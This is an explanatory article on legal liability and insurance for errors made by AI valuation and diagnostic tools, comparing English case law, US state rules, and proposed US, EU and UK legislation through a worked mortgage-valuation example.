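A lender could have this problem if it bought figures from three valuation tools and lent whenever two of them agreed. If all three vendors had carelessly used the same wrong sales data, the lender would still have made the loan even if one tool had been corrected. The lender in the main example doesn't need the rule, because either a correct figure from the vendor or a proper check by the surveyor would have prevented the loan, so both mistakes pass the "but for" test.

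The UKJT also discusses *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), in which workers developed cancer after breathing asbestos under several employers. Scientists couldn't determine which employer's asbestos had caused the cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied this exception outside personal injury, so a lender may be unable to rely on it.

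### The records a claimant needs

Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) advises lawyers to think early about whether the evidence exists and how to preserve it. Its list includes audit logs, metadata, model cards (a developer's summary of what a model is for and how well it performs) and documents about testing. For the valuation, the useful records would be these:

| Record | Who probably has it | What it could show |
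|---|---|---|
| Log of inputs, outputs and user actions | Vendor, perhaps also the surveyor | What the surveyor typed, what came back and how long the surveyor looked at it |
| Version and data history | Vendor | Which model and which floor areas produced the figure |
| Model card and test results | Developer and vendor | Which errors they knew about |
| Written decision on reliability | Surveyor | Whether anyone exercised judgement |

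Most of these records belong to the vendor, whom the lender may not be suing. An English court can order someone outside the lawsuit to disclose relevant documents, but not documents that no longer exist. A lender that suspects a bad valuation should therefore write to both companies immediately and ask them to keep everything.

A&O Shearman report that if a defendant's failure to record or keep information helped create the uncertainty in a case, a court may draw inferences against the defendant or view the claimant's evidence more generously. Surveyors and vendors therefore have a good reason to keep logs, even ones that might embarrass them.

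### The limit on damages for a wrong valuation

A surveyor doesn't promise that house prices won't fall between the loan and the sale, so a surveyor who overvalues a house isn't liable for losses that the lender would have suffered even if the valuation had been right. The House of Lords decided this in *South Australia Asset Management v York Montague* (1996), known as SAAMCO. The same principle later limited the mother's damages in *Khan v Meadows* to the costs of haemophilia.

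In a valuation case, the court first works out the lender's basic loss, meaning how much worse off the lender is than it would have been with careful advice. It then normally limits the damages to the amount of the overvaluation. In the SAAMCO case, the valuer put a property worth £5 million at £15 million. The lender lost about £9.75 million, which was less than the £10 million overvaluation, so the limit made no difference. In *Nykredit v Edward Erdman*, which the Lords decided at the same time, the lender lost more than £3 million but could recover only the £1.4 million overvaluation.

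The surveyor in the example overvalued the house by £100,000, so the lender can recover £100,000 of its £110,000 loss. If the house had really been worth £500,000 and lost the same £60,000 in value, it would have sold for £440,000 and the lender would still have lost £10,000. A more expensive house might have lost more than £60,000, but judges accept that the limit is a rule of thumb.

All this assumes that the lender would have refused the loan if it had known the true value. It might instead have lent 90% of £400,000, which is £360,000, and the borrower might have accepted. The lender would then have lost £20,000 anyway, so the surveyor's mistake would have cost it only £90,000.

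The Supreme Court restated the principle in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021). Grant Thornton, the society's accountants, had wrongly advised that it could use hedge accounting, which would limit the effect on its accounts of changes in the value of its interest-rate swaps. The society relied on this advice when it bought long-term swaps. When the accountants discovered their mistake in 2013, the society was found to have too little capital to satisfy its regulator, and closing the swaps early cost it more than £32 million.

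Two lower courts had held that this cost fell outside the accountants' responsibility, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It said a judge should ask what risk the advice was meant to guard against, and whether that risk caused the loss. Asking what would have happened if the advice had been right is only a way to check the answer. The society had wanted to know whether it could use hedge accounting without running into trouble over its capital, and it had run into that trouble.

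A valuer normally protects the lender against the risk of inadequate security, so the £100,000 limit probably still applies to the surveyor. But some tools recommend a decision rather than a value. If a professional signed a report that said "approve this loan at 90%", the lender could argue that the report was meant to protect it from making a bad loan at all, and might then recover the full £110,000.

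### When the lender was careless too

Under the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945, a court reduces a claimant's damages by whatever it thinks fair, given the claimant's share of the responsibility. The building society in *Manchester* lost half its damages because it had used the swaps too ambitiously. The UKJT expects commercial users of AI to suffer such reductions more often than consumers. A consumer's damages might also be reduced, and Mishcon de Reya cites the UKJT's example of a driver who follows an AI system's route despite knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one exists.

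If the lender was 25% to blame, perhaps because it ignored a warning about the borrower, its damages depend on whether the 25% is deducted before or after the limit is applied. Taking 25% off the £110,000 loss leaves £82,500, but taking it off the £100,000 limit leaves £75,000.

The House of Lords chose between these methods in *Platform Home Loans v Oyston Shipways* (1999), which Estates Gazette reports in full. Two firms had valued a house in Birmingham at £1.5 million when it was worth £1 million. The lender advanced £1.05 million and lost £611,748. The trial judge put 20% of the blame on the lender because it had lent too high a share of the value and had not asked why the borrower, who had paid £375,000 for the house two years earlier, left the purchase price off his form.

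The Court of Appeal applied the £500,000 limit and then took off 20%, which left £400,000. The Lords, by four to one, took the 20% off the whole loss instead, which left £489,398, already below the limit. Lord Millett pointed out that under the Court of Appeal's method, the lender would have borne more than a third of the loss for a fifth of the blame. Lord Cooke, who dissented, thought the valuers had never been responsible for anything above £500,000, so the 20% should come off that figure.

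The majority's method gives the lender in the example £82,500. Lord Millett made two qualifications that could change the figure:

- A judge should calculate the effect of the lender's fault where possible. If a prudent lender would have advanced only 80% of the valuation, this one lent £50,000 too much. It should bear that £50,000 itself and recover £60,000.
- If the lender's fault contributed to the overvaluation, it may be right to reduce the limit as well. A lender that gave the surveyor the wrong floor area to enter into the tool might therefore get only £75,000.

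### Passing the bill to the vendor

When two parties are liable for the same damage in English law, the claimant can generally recover all of it from either. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the one who pays can then claim a fair share from the other, but only if the other was also liable to the claimant. This requirement can be harsh, as in *Drinkwater v Kimber* (1952), an older case that Lord Cooke discussed. A woman was hurt in a collision caused by both her husband and another driver. The law at the time did not let her sue her husband, so the other driver had to pay the full amount.

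The surveyor has the same difficulty with the vendor, which probably owed the lender no duty of care and so isn't liable for the lender's loss, however badly it handled the floor areas. The surveyor's only good claim against the vendor is for breach of contract, and their contract caps the vendor's liability at £12,000. If the cap is enforceable, the surveyor pays the lender £100,000, recovers £12,000 from the vendor and bears the remaining £88,000.

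An NHS trust that has to compensate a patient for a fault in a diagnostic tool is in a better position, because the vendor may well owe the patient a duty. A court can then order the vendor to reimburse the trust in full if the trust did nothing wrong. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin warn that the trust's contract with the vendor may limit or prevent this, so the trust should read it before relying on the Act.

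The surveyor would recover more if the cap failed, but not necessarily everything. If the vendor had promised only to take reasonable care, a court could reduce the damages because the surveyor hadn't checked the figure. If the vendor had promised a particular level of accuracy, English courts generally wouldn't make that reduction. But a surveyor who knew the figure was wrong might get nothing. In *Lambert v Lewis* (1982), a farmer kept using a trailer coupling that was obviously broken, and the trailer came loose and caused a fatal accident. The House of Lords did not let him recover his share of the damages from the firm that had sold him the coupling.

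The £110,000 could therefore be divided in several ways, ignoring interest and legal costs. The last row assumes that the court blames the surveyor and the vendor equally.

| Situation | Lender bears | Surveyor bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lender careful, cap holds | £10,000 | £88,000 | £12,000 |
| Lender 25% at fault, cap holds | £27,500 | £70,500 | £12,000 |
| Lender careful, cap fails | £10,000 | £50,000 | £50,000 |

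### How American states divide the loss

Some American states, like England, keep joint and several liability, under which the claimant can collect the full loss from any liable defendant. Many have moved wholly or partly to several liability, under which each defendant pays only its own share. If a Florida jury in a negligence case put 60% of a $100,000 loss on the appraiser and 40% on the vendor, the lender could collect only $60,000 from the appraiser. It would lose the other $40,000 if the vendor had gone out of business. In Texas, a defendant that is more than 50% responsible may have to pay the full amount, so the same appraiser could owe $100,000.

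Several liability gives the appraiser a strong reason to blame the software. Florida lets a jury assign a share of the fault to a company that nobody has sued, and the claimant can't collect that share from the actual defendants. An American lender may therefore have to sue the vendor from the start, even if its case against the appraiser is stronger.

### What professional indemnity insurance covers

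Professional indemnity insurance, usually called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance in the US, pays when someone sues a professional over a mistake at work. A typical English policy covers liability arising from the firm's professional business and does not specify whether the mistake must begin with a person or a computer. Insurers call this "silent" AI cover. Such a policy would cover the surveyor's £100,000 liability.

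If the policy has an excess of £5,000, the surveyor pays that and the insurer pays £95,000. The insurer can then use the surveyor's rights against the vendor, but the £12,000 cap applies to the insurer too, so it still loses £83,000. It will take this loss into account when the firm renews its policy, and it might reasonably ask why the firm bought a tool on those terms.

A lender's claim usually falls under the policy in force when the lender makes it, not the one in force when the surveyor signed the valuation. If a surveyor signs in 2026 and the claim arrives in 2029, an AI exclusion added in 2028 could apply. A firm that learns of a problem with its tool should tell its insurer straight away, because most policies treat a later claim as if it had arrived in the year the firm reported the problem.

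Policies also commonly exclude liability that a firm has taken on only by contract. If the surveyor has promised to cover the vendor's losses, as some vendors' terms require, the insurer may refuse to pay for that promise. If the same faulty update led the surveyor to overvalue 40 houses, whether these count as 40 claims or one depends on the policy's wording. The surveyor could have to pay an excess on each of 40 claims, or could have a single limit applied to all the losses together.

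### What insurers ask, and what they are seeing

Insurers increasingly want to know which AI tools a firm uses, what it uses them for, and whether a qualified person checks the output before it reaches a client. A surveyor could answer most of these questions from the records that RICS requires.

The answers must be true, because the UK's Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to give its insurer a fair presentation of the risk. If a firm recklessly says that a surveyor checks every figure when nobody does, the insurer can refuse all claims and keep the premium. If the mistake was honest and the insurer would have charged a premium of £10,000 instead of £8,000, the insurer can pay only 80% of the claim, leaving the surveyor to pay £20,000 of the £100,000. Policies for regulated professions often relax these rules for honest mistakes.

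Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, reports that seven of 13 American insurers of law firms had seen more AI-related claims over the past year. Eileen Garczynski of EPIC, the broker behind the survey, said that in earlier years insurers had worried about AI without seeing claims. The sample is small, and the finding doesn't show how many claims there were or what they cost. Claims could also have risen because more people were using AI, even if each user was no more careless than before. In a separate industry survey, 69% of legal professionals said they used generative AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier.

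### The spread of AI exclusions

*AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that American insurers have been able to use standard exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. They come from ISO, which drafts policy forms for much of the industry. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". A chatbot clearly fits that definition. An automated valuation model that produces only a price might not, though an insurer could argue that a price is a response.

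These forms are for general liability policies, which cover claims such as a customer slipping on a wet floor and often exclude professional mistakes anyway. So we can't infer much about how many appraisers have lost their cover from the 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in the United States reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026).

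Exclusions in professional liability (E&O) policies matter far more here, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that these are spreading too. One drafted by the American insurer W. R. Berkley excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. Read literally, it would apply even if the surveyor had used AI only to correct the report's grammar, provided the claim was related to that use.

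John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He is probably right, though brokers have a financial interest in selling cover. In the example, the surveyor would say the loss came from a human failure to check, which the policy is meant to cover, and the insurer would say it came from the tool.

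English law may favour the insurer in that argument. In *Wayne Tank v Employers Liability* (1974), a company's equipment burned down a factory, partly because it was unsuitable and partly because someone had left it running unattended. The company's policy covered careless operation but excluded damage caused by the goods the company supplied. The Court of Appeal held that when a loss has two effective causes and the policy excludes one of them, the insurer doesn't have to pay. To avoid that result, a surveyor would need an exclusion that doesn't apply to work a person should have checked.

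Compulsory insurance terms give English professionals some protection against AI exclusions. Solicitors must buy insurance on minimum terms that allow only certain exclusions, and RICS requires its firms to have cover at least as broad as its own standard wording. A blanket AI exclusion would be hard to reconcile with either requirement, but insurers have more freedom to exclude AI from any cover a firm buys above the compulsory amount. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some UK insurers are expressly including AI in their policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

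### Insurance sold for AI errors

A firm whose policy excludes generative AI can try to buy the missing cover separately. Rosanes reports that no "admitted" American product replaces it. A state licenses admitted insurers and usually protects their customers if the insurers fail. Specialist insurers outside that system can still offer cover.

In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling insurance through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. If a valuation tool's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, a claim might succeed. But a tool that is still 95% accurate gets one valuation in 20 wrong, and the policy might not pay when a surveyor relies on one of those. A surveyor needs cover for a single mistake, so this kind of policy is a poor substitute for ordinary professional indemnity insurance.

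Insurance may suit vendors better. Since 2018, the German insurer Munich Re has insured vendors' promises about how well their AI performs. A vendor with such a policy could afford to promise a level of accuracy and offer a liability cap well above £12,000.

### If the insurer refuses to pay

An exclusion doesn't reduce what the surveyor owes the lender, but it may affect whether the lender gets the money. The last row of this table assumes that the surveying firm is a limited company with only £40,000 of its own and no other debts.

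| Situation, if the vendor's cap holds | Lender bears | Surveyor bears | Insurer bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy pays, £5,000 excess | £10,000 | £5,000 | £83,000 | £12,000 |
| AI exclusion, firm can pay | £10,000 | £88,000 | £0 | £12,000 |
| AI exclusion, firm has £40,000 | £58,000 | £40,000 | £0 | £12,000 |

So an exclusion the lender has never seen could cost it £48,000, and in practice more, because the firm would also have to pay its own lawyers. A patient of an NHS trust faces less of this risk, because a state-backed scheme pays negligence claims against trusts in England.

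If the surveying firm becomes insolvent, the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 lets the lender claim directly from the firm's insurer. But the lender gets only the rights the firm had under the policy, so the insurer can rely on the AI exclusion against the lender too. A lender that accepts valuations prepared with AI should therefore ask to see the firm's policy before it lends, and require the firm to report any change at renewal.

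## Should the law put more of the loss on vendors?

In the main example, the surveyor and the surveyor's insurer bear £88,000 of the lender's loss, and the vendor that loaded the wrong floor areas bears £12,000. Moving more of the loss to the vendor wouldn't help the lender recover more, as long as the surveyor can pay. The main economic argument for changing the rules is that it would change the incentives of vendors and surveyors before the next valuation.

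### The cheapest way to prevent a bad valuation

Yale law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should try to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever can prevent it most cheaply. That party will then pay for the precautions that cost less than the losses they would prevent.

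Both the vendor and the surveyor can prevent a bad valuation, so it is harder to decide who should bear the loss than if only one of them could. Suppose surveyors use a tool for 1,000 valuations a year. If nobody takes precautions, ten are badly wrong, and each of those costs lenders £100,000. The vendor can check its data for £50,000 a year. Comparing each valuation with recent sales would cost the surveyors £100 a house, or £100,000 a year.

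| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Bad valuations | Lenders' losses | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | £0 | 10 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Vendor only | £50,000 | 4 | £400,000 | £450,000 |
| Surveyors only | £100,000 | 2 | £200,000 | £300,000 |
| Both | £150,000 | 1 | £100,000 | £250,000 |

The total cost is lowest when both the surveyors and the vendor take precautions. If the surveyors have to pay for every bad valuation, however careful they were, and can't recover anything from the vendor, they will check the tool's valuations, because spending £100,000 on checks saves them £800,000. The vendor won't check its data, because that would cost it £50,000 and save only the surveyors money. The total cost is then £300,000. If the vendor has to pay for everything instead, it will check its data, but the surveyors will save £100,000 by signing whatever the tool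 produces, and the total cost rises to £450,000.

In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed rules that avoid this problem. He mostly wrote about an injurer and a victim, but the reasoning also works for two businesses. Suppose the vendor pays for every bad valuation unless the surveyor was careless, in which case the surveyor pays. The surveyors will check to avoid having to pay. The vendor then loses £200,000 if it does nothing, or £150,000 if it checks its data and pays for the one error that still gets through, so it checks too.

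A rule that makes each party pay only for its own carelessness has the same effect, but lenders bear the last £100,000, and courts have to decide what a careful vendor would have done. Shavell also pointed out that a business that doesn't have to pay for harm it causes despite being careful may sell too much of a risky product, because the price doesn't include that harm.

English law currently comes close to putting the whole loss on the surveyor. If surveyors are already checking, the vendor's data checks would cost £50,000 and prevent one more loss of £100,000. But with its liability capped at £12,000, the vendor would save at most £12,000 by doing them.

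The surveyors could offer to pay for the data checks, which would cost much less than the loss they prevent. A national firm might negotiate that, or insist on a promise of accuracy with a realistic cap on the vendor's liability. A sole practitioner buying on standard terms can't do either, and couldn't tell whether the vendor had done the checks. So the economic case for changing the law is stronger for small firms than for large ones.

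All these figures are invented, and different ones could make the vendor the party that can prevent the error at lower cost. In practice, which party that is probably depends on the error. A wrong floor area that affects a whole postcode is easiest for the vendor to find, while a missing roof is easiest for the surveyor to notice.

### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which would move American law towards leaving the whole loss with the professional. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would make a developer immune from civil liability for its AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. The bill counts anyone who sells an AI product under their own name as a developer, so it would also protect a vendor who built a tool on another company's model.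 It defines a learned professional as a licensed individual who owes clients a duty of care, which probably includes a state-licensed appraiser.

To get the immunity, the vendor has to provide three things:

- a public model card covering the training data, testing, performance, intended uses and limitations
- the public model specification, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions that users don't see) and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers during training
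- clear documentation telling professionals about the product's known limitations, how it fails and what it is suitable for.

The vendor may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must explain each redaction in writing. The immunity doesn't cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

The vendor also has 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails. Under the bill, a vendor that misses this deadline loses its immunity only if the missing update causes harm after that date. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* overstates the penalty by saying that missing the deadline is enough to lose immunity.

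If the £500,000 valuation had been made in America, with an appraiser instead of the surveyor, this immunity would probably protect the vendor. Loading the wrong floor areas was careless but not reckless, and the model card could be honest without including an error that nobody had noticed. That would change if the vendor had found the error in March, said nothing, and let the appraiser rely on the figure in June.

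Read literally, the immunity blocks claims by clients and also the appraiser's own claim under the contract, even if the vendor broke a promise to meet a certain level of accuracy. A court might look for a way around this result, because otherwise such promises would be worth very little.

The definition of a learned professional creates another difficulty, because it requires someone who "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". A lender could argue that an appraiser who signed without checking the tool's output exercised no such judgment, so the vendor has no immunity. The phrase probably describes the kind of work the professional does rather than their conduct in a particular case, but if the lender were right, a vendor's protection would depend on how careful its customers were.

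According to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, the bill was still with the Senate Commerce Committee in mid-2026, even though it was supposed to take effect in December 2025.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that takes the opposite approach, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025). It would treat AI systems as products and defines them broadly enough to include almost any valuation model. A claimant could sue the developer, a term that would include most vendors, on any of four grounds: careless design, careless warnings, a broken express promise, or a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Only the last is strict liability. For careless design, the claimant would normally have to show that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative, as under much existing American product law.

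The definition of harm is unusual because it includes "financial or reputational injury". Neither the EU's new Product Liability Directive nor the UK's 1987 Act covers purely financial loss, so this definition looks like what the lender needs.

A mortgage lender probably could not sue under the bill. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and its definition of a claimant includes companies, but the section that creates the right to sue gives it only to attorneys general, individuals, their legal representatives and classes of individuals. A home buyer who overpaid because of the valuation could sue, and so perhaps could an appraiser who worked alone and had to compensate the lender herself.

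The bill would also help that appraiser by barring developers from using a contract to waive a customer's rights or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm that the bill covers. A clause capping liability at one year's fees for a product that values houses would be an obvious one to challenge.

An appraiser or a hospital that uses a tool is a "deployer" under the bill. Deployers are liable as developers only if they substantially modify the tool or intentionally misuse it. Signing a figure without checking it doesn't count as either. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss from the case a deployer who has done neither. If the developer is insolvent or out of reach, the deployer may have to pay instead, even if the deployer did nothing wrong. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, so people should still be able to bring ordinary malpractice claims.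 If courts decided that the bill blocks those claims, professionals would have much less reason to check the tool's output.

National Law Review points out that the bill applies to harm that happened before it became law, as long as the lawsuit came afterwards, and that this may be unfair to defendants. Applying the bill to past harm also can't make vendors more careful, because it is too late for them to prevent that harm.

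This bill has made no more progress than the RISE Act. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as being with the Senate Judiciary Committee. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated in August, showed only one enacted federal law, which deals with intimate deepfakes. Both bills will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in January 2027.

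Newer proposals focus more on AI agents and the most powerful models. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports on a draft by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Senate negotiators have also drafted a duty of care for AI firms, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A lender has trouble establishing that a vendor owes it a duty of care, but a statutory duty would help only if it covered businesses like the lender and purely financial loss.

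### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has changed its law slightly. The governor signed Assembly Bill 316 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The new section, set out in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, found no example of a defendant winning by blaming the AI itself. It cited Air Canada, which tried to blame its chatbot and lost. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The final version addresses this concern by expressly allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

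If the valuation had happened in California, the vendor couldn't defend itself by arguing that its model had produced the $500,000 figure autonomously. It could still argue that the appraiser should have checked the figure, and the appraiser could still argue that the vendor had loaded the wrong data. The bill doesn't reduce what the claimant has to prove. Its author called it "a simple but powerful guardrail", according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Its main value may be in preventing the bad argument that the AI acted autonomously from gaining ground as AI systems do more without supervision. The Senate draft on a duty of care would also override state AI laws, possibly including this one, depending on the draft's wording.

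### Europe's withdrawn directive and the UK's review

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside its new rules on defective products. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. It wouldn't have made anyone liable without fault, and it left the kinds of loss a claimant could recover to national law. A lender in Munich would therefore have found it easier to learn about the floor areas, but would have gained no new right to claim for purely financial loss.

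The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among governments, and formally withdrew it on 6 October. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, and suggests that American opposition may have played a part. But the proposal was already in some trouble before the summit. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that critics called the decision a "strategic mistake", while some in the industry hoped it would make a patchwork of rules more consistent. That seems unlikely for liability, because claims based on fault now go back to each country's own law, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie in January 2026.

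No successor seems close. A study for the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* file recommended a regulation covering all software, with a mix of strict and fault-based liability. Consumer and civil-society groups asked the Commission in April 2025 to start drafting new rules immediately. But IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, wanted to see the EU's AI Act fully implemented first. The EU has since postponed many of the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026).

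In the UK, the Law Commission opened its consultation on product liability on 8 October 2026. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) had already called the Consumer Protection Act 1987 "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. In *Product liability*, the Commission provisionally proposes treating software and AI systems as products even when customers download them or use them online. A court could also presume that a product was defective where the evidence was exceptionally difficult to get, and the vendor could try to rebut that presumption. The main proposals don't cover purely financial loss. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to make its final recommendations late that year.

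The proposals therefore have very different effects on a lender that relied on a bad valuation and a patient whose tumour an AI tool missed. In this table, the vendor was careless in both cases.

| Measure | Status | Lender's claim against the vendor | Patient's claim against the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (US) | In committee | Blocked if the vendor made its disclosures | Blocked in the same way |
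| AI LEAD Act (US) | In committee | Probably none, because the lender is a company | Easier, sometimes without proof of carelessness |
| AB 316 (California) | In force | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| AI Liability Directive (EU) | Withdrawn | Better evidence, no new right to financial loss | Better evidence and a possible presumption on causation |
| Law Commission proposals (UK) | Consultation | Unchanged | No need to prove carelessness, even for an online tool |

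### Leaving the professional to answer for it

Senator Cynthia Lummis says that "licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make" (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). There are good reasons for this view. The surveyor chose the tool, could visit the house, charged for an opinion and had to be insured. The client knows whom to sue and doesn't have to work out which of five software companies made the mistake. A vendor that was liable for every assessment a professional signed might also charge much more, or stop selling to small firms. Lummis says that the risk of being sued already discourages investment in tools for professionals.

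A competent professional would miss some AI errors. In one trial, even doctors who had taken a course on AI often followed mistakes planted in the AI's output. A radiologist who misses a tumour despite taking proper care isn't negligent, so if the vendor is immune, the patient may get nothing.

Lummis would answer that disclosure lets professionals choose better tools and avoid the dangerous uses. That is fair for weaknesses the vendor knows about, but disclosure doesn't help with the ones it hasn't looked for. The California committee's analysis warns that immunity "disincentivizes careful planning", and a vendor that can't be sued for carelessness has less reason to look for weaknesses. An earlier California proposal, SB 813, would have required more in return for protection. It would have created a presumption against liability for AI models certified by an approved private body, though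 the value of certification would depend on the certifier's independence.

Keeping professionals answerable doesn't require protecting vendors. Professionals are already liable for careless work, and the RISE Act's operative sections don't add to their duties. Congress could require the same disclosures without granting the immunity, and the disclosures would be just as useful to a surveyor choosing a tool.

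### Making vendors pay without proof of fault

Durbin and Hawley want vendors to be strictly liable for dangerous defects, though their bill also keeps fault-based claims. They are mainly concerned with children harmed by chatbots, rather than with lenders. Durbin says the bill would force companies to develop products "with safety in mind" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The Transparency Coalition compares AI to car brakes and aspirin, which product liability law has covered for generations (quoted in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley introduce bill allowing victims to sue AI companies*). The EU has chosen strict liability for injuries caused by defective software, and the Law Commission provisionally favours the same approach.

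The argument for putting more of the loss on vendors is strongest when the injured person is a patient. She can't inspect the model, and proving that its developer was careless could cost more than her claim is worth. The vendor sees results from thousands of hospitals, can test the tool on all of them, and can spread the cost of the remaining errors through its prices. If those prices then look too high, the tool may have seemed a better bargain than it was because its earlier price left out the cost of its errors.

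One worry is that professionals would stop checking. That is why this was the more expensive of the two extreme rules in the numerical example. Supporters can reply that strict liability for the vendor needn't excuse the professional. A surveyor who signed without checking could still be liable for that, as under Shavell's rule, and face discipline from RICS.

The size of the possible losses is harder to deal with. If a bad update overvalued 5,000 houses by £100,000 each, the vendor could face claims of up to £500 million, which could bankrupt it and leave claimants unpaid. Strict liability for injury, backed by compulsory insurance, might cope with losses on this scale, but unlimited strict liability for purely financial loss probably wouldn't. The EU's decision to exclude purely financial loss therefore looks sensible.

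### Dividing the loss by fault

The European Commission's abandoned directive would have kept liability based on fault and made fault easier to prove. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, has also called for "explicit regulations delineating liability across the AI lifecycle", as quoted in Burges Salmon's *The Law Society response to UK government white paper on AI regulation*. If each party pays for the loss caused by its own failure to take proper precautions, both have a reason to take them. This also seems fair, because a vendor that loaded the wrong data and a surveyor who didn't look at any recent sales have both done something wrong. It is hard to see why a contract that neither the lender nor the borrower had read should put nearly all the loss on only the vendor or only the surveyor.

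But proving fault is expensive because it requires experts. APIL warns that uncertainty over causation will make AI injury cases a very large risk for law firms, so some victims won't find a lawyer. It gives the example of a smart fridge that catches fire after a software update. The owner has the burnt fridge but not the software, and the manufacturer may blame a chip made by a company abroad.

Disclosure orders and presumptions like those the EU considered would reduce this problem. Under English joint liability, the claimant can also leave the defendants to divide the loss among themselves.

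That doesn't yet work for the valuation, because the surveyor can't claim a contribution from a vendor that owed the lender no duty. Parliament could amend the 1978 Act to allow the claim where the vendor's carelessness caused the error, and to stop an unreasonably low cap from defeating it. This would give the vendor a reason to check its floor areas without giving thousands of lenders a new right to sue it. Large firms that knowingly bought a cheap tool with a low cap should probably still be bound by that cap.

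### Does existing law already do enough?

The UKJT is the best-known defender of existing English law. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that the law can largely cope without a special regime for AI. Hughes-Williams and Brain read the UKJT's statement as concluding that reform isn't necessary, but the taskforce holds only that courts can answer the legal questions. It leaves open whether Parliament might prefer different answers.

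According to the Law Gazette, Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, argues that AI doesn't really act alone, because "someone who has decided to deploy AI" is nearly always involved. Negligence law has adapted to railways, cars and computers, and businesses can use contracts to deal with what it doesn't cover. A statute written in 2026 might also fit the tools of 2030 badly. The Consumer Protection Act's definition of a product, for example, made sense in 1987 but fits today's AI tools less well.

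The Law Society welcomed the statement, but its vice president, Brett Dixon, identified two remaining uncertainties, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain*. The first is how product liability applies to AI, whether built into a physical product or sold as standalone software. The second is what happens when AI causes harm and there is no evidence that anyone was negligent. Before the final statement came out, the Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, told the Law Gazette that it "needs to be easier to legally prove what caused AI harm".

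Lavy accepts that both problems exist, but thinks the causation problem is more theoretical than real because courts have resolved difficult cases such as those about asbestos. He may be right about injuries, but courts haven't extended the asbestos exception to financial loss, and it took years of litigation by dying workers and their families to establish. APIL also fears that a court might treat an AI's newly learned behaviour as breaking the chain of causation, which would leave an injured person with nobody to sue.

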